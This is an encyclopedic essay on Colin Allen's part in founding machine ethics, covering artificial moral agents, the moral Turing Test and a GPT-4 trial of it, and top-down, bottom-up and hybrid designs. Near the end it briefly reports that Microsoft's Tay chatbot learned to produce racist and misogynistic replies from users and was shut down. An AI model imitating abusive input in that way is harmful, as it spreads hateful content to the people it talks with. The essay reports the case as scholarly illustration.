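# Colin Allen's influence on the founding of machine ethics

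## How machine ethics became a field, and Allen's part in it

Machine ethics, sometimes called machine morality or artificial morality, is the study of how to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. Its researchers hope to build an artificial moral agent (AMA), a machine designed to take moral considerations into account when choosing what to do. The philosopher Colin Allen and two co-authors used that term in the title of a 2000 paper, before the field had regular meetings or an agreed name. Allen then worked on the subject for about a decade with Wendell Wallach, a scholar at Yale University's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics.

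In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) distinguished machine ethics from the older field of computer ethics. Computer ethics concerns what people do with their computers, while machine ethics concerns what the machines themselves do. For example, a bank might use a program to decide on loans. Whether the bank may give the program its customers' private data is a question in computer ethics. Whether the program can recognize that refusing a loan would harm somebody, and give that harm some weight, is a question in machine ethics. Allen and his co-authors also distinguished machine ethics from the philosophy of technology. Philosophers of technology may try to make engineers aware of the values they bring to a design, whereas people in machine ethics want the machine to have some capacity to make ethical decisions itself.

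### An invitation from a journal

Allen came to machine ethics from outside ethics. "I am not an ethicist!" he said in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, an interview he gave soon after he and Wallach published their book on the subject. He described himself there as a philosopher of science and of mind who had worked mostly on animal cognition until the 2000 paper. He did, however, take courses in artificial intelligence and write software as a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles, in the 1980s, when research on neural networks was taking off.

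The paper began when the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* invited Allen to contribute an article on any subject he liked, because he had written a logic textbook and some software to help students learn logic. While looking for a topic, he found a well-known figure in AI asking philosophers to explain how to build machines that act ethically. His two accounts differ a little. In the earlier interview, he said the question was on a list of topics where philosophers could help. In a podcast for the Carnegie Council more than a decade later, he remembered it as a chance comment and said he could no longer find the quotation. He thought it came from somebody like Marvin Minsky or John McCarthy, two of the pioneers of AI.

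Allen soon felt out of his depth on the ethics, so he brought in Gary Varner, a colleague who was an ethicist. Jason Zinser was the third author. They first asked whether a computer could compute what an ethical theory such as Immanuel Kant's or Jeremy Bentham's requires, and found the theories too abstract to give an engineer specific enough advice. They also discussed how to recognise success, and proposed a moral Turing Test, in which judges compare a machine's moral answers with a human's. The paper's title, "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent", plays on a work by Kant. Allen later called the title pretentious, but it described their plan to open a discussion by going through the possible approaches and their likely limits.

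Allen has said that he at first treated his animal research and machine ethics as separate projects. Later he saw that animal behavior gives some idea of what might be possible for machines that are not full moral agents, since animals often behave well toward one another without, as far as anyone knows, reflecting on what they ought to do.

### What others had written before 2000

Several people had worked on ethical machines before Allen. When he looked for earlier work he found, in his words, "not very much", which is a fair description of the quantity.

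The term "machine ethics" is older than the field. In a 1987 article for *AI Magazine*, "A Question of Responsibility", the science journalist Mitchell Waldrop argued that intelligent machines will embody values whether or not their programmers intend it. He suggested that people might need "a theory and practice of machine ethics" in the spirit of the three laws that the novelist Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots. Waldrop gets the credit for the term, but he did not go on to develop the theory.

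James Gips, in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, came much closer to what Allen and his co-authors would do. Gips, a computer scientist at Boston College, went through the main families of ethical theory and asked which of them could serve as the basis for a program. The paper usually carries the date 1995, when it appeared in the collection *Android Epistemology*, but Gips had presented a version at a workshop in Florida in May 1991. He was quite concrete. A robot that judges actions by their consequences, he wrote, needs a way to describe the present situation, a way to generate possible actions, a way to predict what each would lead to, and a way to score the result. The score has the form

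∑ *wᵢpᵢ*

where *pᵢ* measures how well person *i* fares and *wᵢ* is the weight that the robot gives to that person. An egoist gives itself a weight of 1 and everybody else 0; a utilitarian weights all people equally. Gips doubted that anyone could measure happiness in a form that a robot could add up, and he saw more hope in systems of moral rules, provided that somebody could work out what the robot should do when the rules conflict. He also noticed that Aristotle's idea of acquiring virtue through practice fits well with neural networks, which learn from training.

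Gips was already writing of a "new field" and distinguishing it from the traditional topic of "computers and ethics". Allen, Wallach and Smit drew roughly the same distinction fifteen years later. Gips credited another paper at the same workshop, by Jack Adams-Webber and Kenneth Ford, with the first actual computer system for ethical reasoning that he had heard of.

The philosopher Peter Danielson followed in 1992 with *Artificial Morality: Virtuous Robots for Virtuous Games*, arguably the first book to use computational methods to model moral reasoning. Danielson wrote programs that played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating but both do worse if both cheat. He used them to study whether an agent that accepts moral constraints can do well against agents that pursue only their own advantage. He was mainly interested in whether it is rational to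 be moral, and less in how to make a working machine safe for the people around it.

By 2000 the field had a name that hardly anyone used, a survey of candidate theories, at least one program and one book. It did not yet have a group of people who met regularly and built on one another's work.

### From Baden-Baden to two books

That group began to form in Germany. In 2002 the International Conference on Systems Research, Informatics and Cybernetics, in Baden-Baden, included a workshop on the cognitive, emotional and ethical aspects of decision-making in humans and in AI. George Lasker, the conference organiser, asked Iva Smit to chair the workshop, and Wallach co-chaired it with her in several later years. The participants included Allen; Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford; his wife, Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut; and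 Nick Bostrom, later famous for his book *Superintelligence*. Allen, Smit and Wallach went on to write together, and their work included a 2005 paper on top-down, bottom-up and hybrid ways of building an AMA.

The Andersons gave the field its name in practice. In 2004 they and Chris Armen presented "Towards Machine Ethics" at a workshop of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and in the autumn of 2005 they organised the first AAAI symposium on machine ethics, in Arlington, Virginia. By then people were presenting actual systems and methods, including a program that learned to apply the duty of informed consent, an attempt to mechanise the logic of obligation and permission, a neural network that evaluated ethical decisions, and a tool for analysing rules case by case. Meanwhile, Gianmarco Veruggio had started a related series of meetings in Sanremo, Italy, in 2004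 under the name "roboethics". These focused mainly on the ethical problems people create by building increasingly capable robots.

The Andersons also edited a special issue of the journal *IEEE Intelligent Systems* on machine ethics in the summer of 2006. "Why Machine Ethics?" appeared there, as did a paper by James Moor, a philosopher already well known in computer ethics, who sorted machines into four kinds. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences. Designers build an implicit ethical agent to avoid unethical outcomes, without giving it any ethics to reason with. An explicit ethical agent can reason about ethics. A full ethical agent can also make and justify moral judgements as a person does, which for Moor requires consciousness, intentionality and free will. Researchers still use this scheme, and it helped the field state its aim, since most researchers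 wanted explicit agents and left full ones aside. The field's name was less settled. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, published in Philosophy Now, Moor defended "robot ethics" as a legitimate field of research but added that he was not committed to any particular term.

Oxford University Press published Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong* in 2009 and advertised it as the first book to examine the challenge of building artificial moral agents. Danielson's book had appeared seventeen years earlier, so that claim holds only on a narrow reading of "building". Wallach described the book's purpose more modestly in Carnegie Council's *Creative Reflections on the History & Role of AI Ethics* (2021), saying that he and Allen wrote it to map a "then newly born field". The book cites about 450 sources, roughly 100 of which deal with the main questions of machine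 ethics.

The book also gave the field some vocabulary. Wallach and Allen placed machines along two dimensions, autonomy and sensitivity to ethical considerations. A machine has operational morality when its designers can foresee the situations it will meet and decide the right responses in advance. In more open surroundings, where designers cannot do this, a machine needs functional morality, the ability to detect the morally relevant features of a situation and choose accordingly. They placed this short of the full moral agency of human beings. Allen warned that these distinctions were not sharp, and said that apart from a few projects there was little work on the kind of sensitivity that functional morality needs. He attributed this to the newness of the field and the difficulty of bringing together engineers, who like well-defined problems, and philosophers, who like controversial ones.

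It is hard to separate Allen's share of the book from Wallach's because they wrote only what both could accept. Wallach was more sceptical than Allen about whether machines could ever have the higher capacities that refined moral judgement requires, while Allen thought it possible in principle. In the Carnegie Council podcast with Allen, Wallach said that leaving out their differences was perhaps one of the book's greatest failings, and Allen said that a number of people had told him they wished the book had included that debate.

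Cambridge University Press published the Andersons' collection *Machine Ethics* in 2011. It gathered work from across the field, including work from before 2000 such as Gips's article, which Anderson and Anderson (2011) called "seminal" in their introduction to the part on approaches. The field now had a symposium, a special issue, a monograph and an anthology from a major press, so newcomers could find it and study it.

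### Was Allen a founder?

Others also have a claim to have founded machine ethics. *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) presents the Andersons as the field's "inspirers and originators", but it is an interview with the couple, who are also among its authors, so it is not a neutral source. In it, Michael Anderson dates the idea to the turn of the century, which would make it about as old as Allen's paper, though the publications listed in the interview begin in 2004. The Andersons have a claim even if they were not first, because they organised the symposium and edited both the special issue and the anthology. Their research programme also had a definite thesis, that ethics is computable and that ethical principles can guide what an autonomous system does, and they tried to demonstrate it with working programs. Allen's contribution in these years was mostly conceptual.

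Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders have a narrower claim. In "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004), they argued that an artificial agent can count as a moral agent without having a mind or free will, and that we can hold it to moral standards without holding it responsible as we would a person. This is a theory of moral agency, whereas Allen and his co-authors had started with the engineering question of how to build a machine that behaves acceptably, whatever the right theory of agency turns out to be.

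In 2019, Winfield, Michael and colleagues credited a wider group in *Machine Ethics*, their introduction to a special issue of the *Proceedings of the IEEE*. They wrote that a handful of authors had established the field "de facto", and named Allen and his co-authors, as well as Peter Asaro, Moor, Thomas Powers, the Andersons, and Wallach and Allen. The list seems a fair record of the people whose work others picked up after 2000, but it is less good as a history of the idea. Winfield and colleagues also wrote that the earliest works on machine ethics were less than twenty years old, which leaves out Gips and Danielson.

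Allen was a founder of machine ethics in the sense that he was one of several people who turned scattered work into a continuing subject. He was not the first to think of the question, and he did not name or organise the field. In 2000 he and his co-authors gave the engineering problem a target, the artificial moral agent (AMA), and proposed a test of success, in a journal that AI researchers read. Unlike Waldrop, Allen then stayed with the subject long enough to build on that work. He has made a similarly limited claim for himself, saying that he was lucky to get in "on the ground floor" and hoped to inspire others to better work.

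The phrase "artificial moral agent" is in the title of the paper Allen wrote with Varner and Zinser in 2000, and Allen, Wallach and Smit were using the abbreviation AMA freely by 2006. Winfield and colleagues nevertheless credit Wallach and Allen with coining the phrase in *Moral Machines*, published in 2009. This common mistake makes the 2000 paper look less important than it was and moves credit from Varner and Zinser to Wallach, who had no part in that paper. The moral Turing Test also appeared in the 2000 paper before the book. Anthony Beavers, in *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism*, correctly traces the test to Allen, Varner and Zinser and treats its appearance in the book as a repetition. The 2000 paper's title does not establish whether anybody had used the phrase "artificial moral agent" earlier.

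## Allen's case for building artificial moral agents, and the replies to it

Allen's main argument for building artificial moral agents is in "Why Machine Ethics?", the 2006 article he wrote with Wallach and Smit. The Andersons reprinted it in their 2011 volume as the fourth of 31 chapters, in the part on the importance of the field. The table of contents lists no other chapter by Allen. Allen and colleagues seem to have changed very little for the reprint. The opening paragraphs differ by a few words, the twelve references are the same, and the sentences the Andersons quoted in their introduction also appear in the 2006 article. The argument in the 2011 volume therefore predates *Moral Machines*, the book in which Wallach and Allen developed it.

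### From driverless trains to "ethical subroutines"

The argument starts from machines that people were already using. In 2006 driverless trains were common at airports and were beginning to run on metro systems such as those of Paris and Copenhagen. Allen and colleagues imagined such a train out of control and approaching a fork, with five railway workers on one track and a child on the other. The control system would send the train down one of the tracks, and they described the systems of the time as "ethically oblivious". The case is a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. It is slightly strained, because readers have to suppose that the train had information about who was on the tracks.

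Their other example is more ordinary. Allen once drove from Texas to California and did not use a certain credit card until he was almost 2,000 miles from home. The card company's computer flagged his account as suspicious, and he could not buy fuel until he phoned to explain. Little was at stake, but they asked how people would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation.

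The authors argued that engineers cannot settle all such cases in advance because nobody fully understands the finished machine. Hundreds of engineers may work on it, and different companies build different components. Each team can know its own part well, but nobody can foresee how the whole machine will respond to a new combination of inputs.

This is why they thought ordinary product safety was not enough. If a toaster catches fire, nobody blames the toaster, though its designers may be at fault. An autonomous system that causes harm in ignorance is equally blameless, but people are still harmed. To keep harm low, the system itself has to consider the harm its options might cause and choose accordingly. For this, they wrote, machines would need "ethical subroutines", a phrase they borrowed from *Star Trek*.

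The argument also needs the premise that people will deploy autonomous systems anyway. Without it, someone could accept the rest of the argument and still conclude that unpredictable machines should not run trains. Allen and his co-authors held this premise, writing that autonomous systems were coming "whether we like it or not" and calling the design of AMAs "necessary and inevitable". But they added that if there turn out to be clear limits on what people can develop or manage, humans should intervene more and rely less on autonomous machines.

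A further difficulty is that an ethical subroutine is itself part of a complicated system. If engineers cannot foresee how the whole system will behave, they cannot be sure how the subroutine will behave inside it. The argument is therefore a reason to look for a remedy, but it does not establish that this one would work.

### Moral behaviour without full moral agency

None of this requires a machine that really is a moral agent. Philosophers and lawyers often reserve that status for sentient beings with free will, and the three authors disagreed about whether the right program could give a computer a mind. They set the question aside because, either way, the engineers' task is to get machines "to act as if they were moral agents". They also did not want to speculate about the far future, and in *The Future of Moral Machines* Allen (2011) was sceptical of predictions of a sudden leap to superhuman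 intelligence.

Some ethicists disliked applying the word "autonomy" to trains and software, because in Kant's philosophy it means the capacity to act on reasons that one has reflected on. Allen told the Carnegie Council in 2022 that he used the word in a more modest sense, for machines that people allow to act in the world, or to drive human decisions, without checking each output.

The two dimensions in *Moral Machines* are autonomy, in this humbler sense, and ethical sensitivity. A machine can have much of one and little of the other. An autopilot flies a plane on its own but cannot weigh the interests of the people on board. The Andersons' program MedEthEx, which advises on dilemmas in medical ethics, takes account of a patient's wishes but does not act. A machine with little of either has operational morality at most. Functional morality, as Allen explained it, requires both. Full moral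 agency would require a great deal of both, although Allen thought it an open question whether there is any limit to what machines can do.

Allen worried that machines were gaining autonomy much faster than sensitivity. Wallach and Allen therefore wanted work on functional morality to begin at once, even if full agency was a long way off. Some of their aims were modest. For example, Allen thought a robot should be able to notice when it has made somebody angry or sad, and treat this as a reason to re-evaluate what it did. It should not always give way, since the right decision can also upset people. He was more wary of robots that display emotions, such as Kismet, a robotic head built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. If Kismet looks sad when a person does, the person may credit it with empathy it does not have.

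### The moral Turing Test

If the aim is acceptable behaviour, researchers need a way to tell whether a machine has achieved it. Allen, Varner and Zinser started from the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge questions a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The simplest moral version limits the conversation to morality. This still rewards a machine for talking well, so they also proposed a version based on conduct. The judge reads pairs of descriptions of actual, morally significant actions, one by a human and one by an AMA, with all identifying details removed. The machine fails if the judge identifies it more often than chance.

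A machine could fail this test by behaving better than people do. The 2000 paper therefore included a comparative version, in which the judge decides whether the human or the machine is more moral, and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the human. Allen and his co-authors worried that being indistinguishable from a human might be too low a standard, since people often behave badly. The comparative version does not remove this doubt, because it still measures the machine against a human. They also saw that a good overall score could hide one appalling action among many decent ones.

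Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) seem to have been the first to run either version systematically. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, they tried both on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023 and since superseded. They took ten short scenarios from earlier research on how people judge wrongdoing. Five described moral wrongs, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five described breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They asked 68 undergraduates to explain in a few sentences why each act was or was not wrong, and kept the best answer for each scenario. For GPT-4 they used the first answer it gave, with a limit of 600 characters. The participants were a representative sample of US adults, and the analysis included 286 of them (the abstract gives 299).

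The participants first compared the answers in each pair without knowing that a computer had written any of them. Only seven guessed that some of the answers did not come from humans. Aharoni and colleagues scored each participant's preferences from −10, for always preferring the computer's answer across the ten pairs, to +10, for always preferring the human's. The overall median was −1.4. The preference for GPT-4 was strongest on intelligence, with a median of −3, and participants also rated it higher on virtue, fairness and trustworthiness. They showed no clear preference on compassion, emotionality or bias. GPT-4 thus passed the comparative test, with many participants modestly preferring its answers.

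The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked participants to identify it. Four in five participants were right more than half the time. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 82% across the ten pairs and was reliably above chance in nine of them, so GPT-4 failed the original test. The researchers suggested that the quality of its answers may have given it away. Word choice and length may also have done so, since about 70% of participants mentioned each, and GPT-4's answers were longer on average (405 characters against 324).

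Aharoni and colleagues did not let participants question GPT-4, and they did not ask it to imitate a person. The human standard was also fairly low, since even the best of the 68 undergraduates wrote only a few sentences. The result is better evidence of how people judged short pieces of moral prose than of how GPT-4 would behave. The researchers worried that people might accept harmful moral advice because it sounds good.

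This is close to a general objection to the test. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, distinguished between judging actions and performing them. Somebody may correctly say that it is good to help people in need, yet never help anyone. They argued that the test measures only the ability to judge, as Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz had argued in 2016. The objection is strong against the conversational version and the GPT-4 trial, but weaker against the version about conduct, because there the judge reads about what the machine has done. Thomas and Hussain replied that a description of an action is not the action. That is true, but judges and juries in court also work from descriptions, and what matters is whether the descriptions are accurate and cover enough cases.

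Bohn (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, defended the test as a good "sufficiency test" for acting morally, meaning that passing is good evidence that a machine acts morally, but failing does not prove that it doesn't. It would then matter little that GPT-4 was detected. But Thomas and Hussain deny that passing is sufficient, since a machine could give all the right answers and then act differently. Diane Proudfoot responded to Bohn later in 2024 with "Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test", and Bohn published a reply defending the test in 2025.

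### Who is responsible?

Some critics objected to the word "agent" because they feared that people who call machines agents will find it easier to disown what their machines do. Allen took this seriously, but he thought the phrase "artificial moral agent" might have the opposite effect, because it sounds odd enough to remind users not to overestimate the machine. This does not seem like a good guess, since Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, cite evidence that people tend to treat robots as morally responsible even when the robots clearly are not. Formosa and Ryan still support building artificial moral agents, because they think that law and convention can assign the responsibility. For example, a dog's owner is responsible for what it does without controlling its every move, and users of self-driving cars could pay a compulsory tax or insurance premium to cover the risks they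 impose on others.

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher who works on computer ethics, raised a deeper objection. Her chapter in the 2011 volume is titled "Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents". In her view, a computer system has no intentions of its own, but it embodies the intentions of the people who made it and so plays a part in what humans do with it. In 2008 she and Keith Miller had argued that designers should keep responsibility tied to humans. Wallach recalled that she challenged *Moral Machines* by asking why he and Allen were focusing on autonomy at all. People and machines work together in what she called sociotechnical systems, where humans often decide the machine's role. She thought it better to ask how to arrange those systems to produce acceptable decisions.

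Wallach and Allen answered their critics in "Moral Machines: Contradiction in Terms or Abdication of Human Responsibility?", published in an MIT Press collection in 2012. By Allen's account, they took up about half a dozen criticisms and said that their book had already dealt with all of them except Johnson's. They admitted there was much more to say about the systems in which machines and people work.

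Allen conceded more in his 2022 interview with the Carnegie Council. He had come to think that in most interactions with people, machines "remain fundamentally dumb" and the humans do the adapting. A friend of his had played an online game in which a neural network guesses what the player is drawing. The network did not learn during play, but it showed her drawings that it had classified correctly, and she started to draw like them. She told Allen that the network got better as she used it. Allen thought this kind of adaptation can cause ethical problems, because people stop noticing what the machine cannot do. He suggested that drivers of partly automated cars might practise in a simulator for situations where the software is likely to fail, as pilots do.

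Allen's more recent work with Brett Karlan, a postdoctoral researcher, is about the wisdom of the people who design, sell and use AI, where wisdom means knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. But he said he did not go "all the way" with Johnson, and that building better machines was still a big part of the task. His partial agreement with Johnson matters for the 2006 argument because, if engineers cannot predict a machine, one possible response is to give it moral capacities and another is to train the people around it or change their roles. Allen now thinks both are necessary.

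### Are there good reasons to build them?

*Moral Machines* was mostly about how to build artificial moral agents, though, as the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews pointed out, Wallach and Allen also asked whether the world needs them and whether people want computers to make moral decisions. Critics later returned to the question of need. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins made the most systematic attack in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018). They rejected all the reasons that machine ethicists had offered, quoting Allen's work for two of them, inevitability and complexity. They also called for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. Formosa and Ryan then answered their arguments point by point.

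Allen and Wallach had already softened their claim of inevitability slightly by the 2012 paper, which called AMAs inevitable only "in a weak sense". Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accepted that machines will enter hospitals and other places where lives are at stake, but denied that anybody has to give them a moral role there. Their example was Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator when the caller's speech and breathing suggest a heart attack. The operator still decides what to do. Formosa and Ryan agreed about Corti, but pointed out that a self-driving car has no time to consult anybody before a crash. This shows that some machines will have to act alone, but it does not make AMAs inevitable, because people could still decide not to build the cars.

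"Why Machine Ethics?" (2006) makes the argument from complexity. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins replied that people can restrict where a complex machine operates. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go, but this harms no one because it can only play Go. For machines that work among people, Robbins later proposed "envelopment", which means closing off the machine's surroundings, as a dishwasher encloses the washing of dishes. Self-driving cars would have their own zones, without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan objected that such zones would leave everyone else exposed to human drivers, who are more dangerous, and that a car could still break down or an animal could get in. Envelopment is a good answer where it is cheap, as in a factory, and the 2006 paper did not really address it.

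Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also found it inconsistent to claim both that machines need ethics because they are unpredictable and that people will trust them once they have ethics. Formosa and Ryan partly agreed. A weapon that may decide not to explode if it detects a child is harder to predict than an ordinary bomb, so moral capacities could raise or lower trust depending on the machine and its use.

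Another reason, which Allen and his co-authors had also given, is that trying to build AMAs will teach people about human morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubted this, because people do not reason by applying ethical theories, and emotion and circumstance strongly affect their judgements. Formosa and Ryan cited in reply the Andersons' claim that machine learning had extracted a previously unstated principle of medical ethics from experts' judgements. Even if that claim is right, it is a reason to do research on AMAs and has little bearing on whether to sell them.

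The main disagreement is over safety. Lawnmowers have guards and lift doors have sensors, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins saw no reason to treat robots differently. If the goal is to prevent harm, they wrote, engineers should build safe robots and call them that, because the word "moral" invites people to believe that the robot cares about them. Formosa and Ryan replied that safety is not enough in three kinds of case:

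- when doing nothing allows harm, as when a robot that would never push anyone into a river also makes no attempt to rescue a person who has fallen in;
- when the machine has to weigh one person's safety against another's;
- when safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses medicine.

They did not conclude that every machine needs moral capacities. A toaster only has to be safe.

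Their simplest example of an AMA is a car that, when it cannot avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number, because it follows a rule to maximise happiness. In Wallach and Allen's scheme this is arguably still operational morality, since the designers foresaw the situation and chose the response, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept such a car as a safety feature with an unpleasant rule. The patient who refuses medicine makes a better case for functional morality. The Andersons designed a system called EthEl for this situation, and it has to weigh the harm of a missed dose against the patient's right to decide, a balance that changes with the patient and the drug. A sensor or a guard cannot do that, so the choice is between a machine that can weigh these considerations and a human who stays close enough to do so.

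## Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid: the division and its use

A system like EthEl needs some standard for weighing such considerations. Its builders can write the standard down or let the system learn it. In their 2005 paper *Artificial Morality*, Allen, Smit and Wallach called the first approach top-down and the second bottom-up. They expected that a capable artificial moral agent would need a hybrid of the two.

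### The three approaches

Designers who work top-down start from an ethical theory, or from a set of rules such as the Ten Commandments, and look for algorithms that would make a machine follow it. The main attraction is that the machine's moral commitments are explicit. In his interview about *Moral Machines*, Allen said the rules can also be used to explain a decision afterwards. However, rules specific enough to apply unambiguously in all circumstances are hard to write. Some rules also lead to what he and Wallach called a "computational black hole", where the machine would have to gather and process an impossible amount of information before it could decide. Utilitarianism is the obvious example, because the consequences of an action have no natural end.

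Designers who work bottom-up try to provide "environments in which appropriate behavior is selected or rewarded", as Allen and colleagues wrote in 2005. They drew on Alan Turing's suggestion of educating a computer like a child, and on biologists' work on how cooperation evolves. Wallach (2007) also counted an engineer's ordinary fine-tuning of a system as bottom-up, and warned that evolving any complex agent inside a computer is difficult. Learning systems can respond to new situations on limited information, but it is often unclear why complicated ones act as they do. In 2006 Allen and colleagues wrote that copying the way children develop might be the most practicable route to machine ethics, but that it might not produce moral machines, since children do not reliably become moral adults.

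A bottom-up designer may still use a moral theory to decide which behaviour counts as success, but the theory does not determine how the machine makes its decisions. Later writers often reduce the division to a contrast between rules and data and omit this point, which matters for the main objection to the scheme.

The 2005 paper was vaguest about hybrids. Allen, Smit and Wallach thought that rules and learning each capture part of "a sophisticated moral sensibility". They listed some technologies that designers might combine, such as neural networks and conventional computers, but did not give a design.

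### Where the names came from

Allen says that the 2000 paper's question about computing Kant's or Bentham's theory became the "top down" approach in his book with Wallach, though the name had appeared earlier, in the title of the 2005 paper. The 2000 paper already contained part of the contrast. In it, Allen, Varner and Zinser thought approaches that start from a theory "safer" than some others because they promise "an idealistic standard to govern the actions of AMAs". Varner and Zinser therefore share credit with Allen for the top-down part of the scheme, as Smit and Wallach do for the division into three.

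Later writers have not always been consistent about which paper first proposed the hybrid approach. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) attributed it to the 2005 paper. In the journal version, *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) wrote that a 2008 paper with Wallach as first author had suggested it first.

### A robot, its owner and a stranger

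Suppose a household robot is carrying its owner's shopping home when a stranger falls in the street. "Why Machine Ethics?" raises the question of whether a robot should rush to help a stranger if this delays a job for its owner. Allen and colleagues left the question open, and wondered whether the owner should be able to choose the setting. The question is useful for comparing the approaches.

Suppose a robot bringing its owner a bag comes across an injured stranger. A robot with a utilitarian program compares the harm of leaving the stranger with the harm of arriving late. This is easy if the bag contains ice cream, but if it contains insulin, the robot has to estimate within a few seconds how soon the owner needs it, how badly the stranger is hurt and whether somebody else is about to stop. A robot with two rules, to help people in danger and to do what its owner asks, has less to calculate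 but needs a ranking of the two rules. It will walk past a dying man if obeying the owner comes first, and anyone can stop it by pretending to fall if helping comes first.

A bottom-up robot might learn from thousands of recorded cases in which people did or did not stop. It could probably recognise a kind of fall that no programmer had thought of. But if most people in the recordings hurried past, the robot will tend to hurry past too, and its owner may never find out why.

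Allen's hybrid has a trained layer that reacts quickly and a slower process that reviews the results. This robot stops because its training has made it inclined to help. Later it learns that its owner went three hours without insulin. It compares this outcome with its principles and either retrains the reaction, so that next time it calls an ambulance and walks on, or revises the principles. Allen thought that much of the review would have to happen after the action, because sometimes only then can an agent know whether it has affected somebody's welfare or violated a right. He admitted that such a system would be very hard to build, and that this was perhaps the point where the project "really does slide down the slope into science fiction".

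### Virtue as a hybrid

Wallach and Allen called their hybrid virtue-based because it partly resembles Aristotle's ethics. For Aristotle, people become generous or brave through practice, much as they learn a craft, but they also need judgement to see what generosity requires in a particular case. The practice resembles bottom-up training, while the reflection and the idea of the character one is aiming at can come from the top down. Gips had already connected Aristotle's account of practice with neural networks, so Wallach and Allen mainly added the reflection that corrects the habit.

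Allen used an everyday example to show why rules alone would not be enough. "Never borrow a tool without asking" is a good rule, but people want an agent that can recognise when borrowing without asking is acceptable or even obligatory. He thought of duties, consequences and dispositions as separate dimensions of a decision, none of which always outranks the others. In 2006 he, Wallach and Smit had stated the virtue theorist's view more strongly, calling the design of AMAs a problem "of moral psychology, not moral calculation".

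Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, found that researchers had seldom used virtue ethics. They suggested that this was because it is unclear whether a machine can have a character, observers cannot tell from actions alone whether an agent is virtuous, and programmers find rules easier to implement than virtues. These are good reasons not to promise a virtuous machine, but they count less against the structure Allen had in mind, since a machine can have trained reactions and a process for reviewing them without having a character.

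### How machine ethicists have used the scheme

Tolmeijer and colleagues called the 2005 division the "most influential and widely referenced scheme" for sorting the ways of implementing ethics in machines. They searched eight databases, followed up the results by hand, and ended with 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines. They classified each machine by its ethical theory, its technology and other features, including whether it was top-down, bottom-up or hybrid. They sent their classifications to 45 of the systems' authors. Of the 18 who replied, six agreed and twelve proposed changes or extra citations, mostly minor. This suggests that builders can recognise their own work in the survey's categories, although fewer than half of those contacted replied, and the replies covered every feature, not just this division.

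The scheme does not capture whether a machine combines ethical theories. Tolmeijer and colleagues also used "hybrid" for machines that do, such as one that follows a list of duties and maximises happiness only when the duties conflict. Such a machine can still be entirely top-down if its designers wrote down both parts. The survey also left out simulations in which researchers only watch ethics emerge, for example through an evolutionary algorithm without any validation. That was reasonable in a survey of working methods, but it excluded some research of the kind that had inspired the bottom-up category.

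An algorithm for kidney exchange is a practical hybrid, because its designers set its aim but took its priorities among patients from the public. In such an exchange, patients who each have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors. Rachel Freedman and colleagues, in "Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values" (2020), first asked people which facts about patients would be acceptable grounds for giving some of them priority. They then asked people to choose between two imaginary patients at a time, who differed in such things as age and drinking habits, and estimated from the answers how much weight each kind of patient should get. The algorithm still looks for the largest possible number of transplants, and uses the weights to choose between solutions that tie on that number. In simulations, using the weights had a significant effect on who received a kidney, though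 their exact values mattered little beyond the order in which they ranked the patients.

The scheme and the ideas behind it are still in use. In a 2025 doctoral thesis at Lund University, Stenseke argued that people should develop moral machines "bottom-up", meaning with close attention to the human practices in which the machines will operate. This differs somewhat from the 2005 sense, since a designer could study a hospital closely and then write rules for it. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) adds explicit reasoning about what an agent ought to do to reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The paper notes that rewarding a machine for the outcomes of its actions tends to fit a consequentialist view of ethics. If so, a bottom-up designer who wants to leave the choice of ethical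 theory open may partly settle it by choosing this learning method.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) also sorts methods into the three categories, but credits the division to the paper on Delphi, a program trained on people's moral judgements. Its examples of top-down work oddly include a tool for testing how language models handle social issues across cultures. A test does not give the model any rules to follow, so the paper is using the name "top-down" without its original definition.

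### Can a machine learn what it ought to do?

The most serious philosophical objection is that bottom-up learning confuses what people do with what they ought to do. Kim and colleagues raised it against the 2005 paper by name. They rely on the logical principle that no valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a moral conclusion. The fact that few people are honest does not imply that dishonesty is ethical. Likewise, if a machine acquires norms through simulated evolution, this shows only that those norms evolved.

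Their best-known example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot designed to learn from conversations on Twitter. When users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it replied in kind, and Microsoft shut it down. A robotic wheelchair did better, learning from pedestrians to keep to the right. But Kim and colleagues pointed out that it might have learned to jostle people if its designers had trained it on a crowded New York street. It behaved well because its designers had chosen good examples, and that choice supplied the moral standard.

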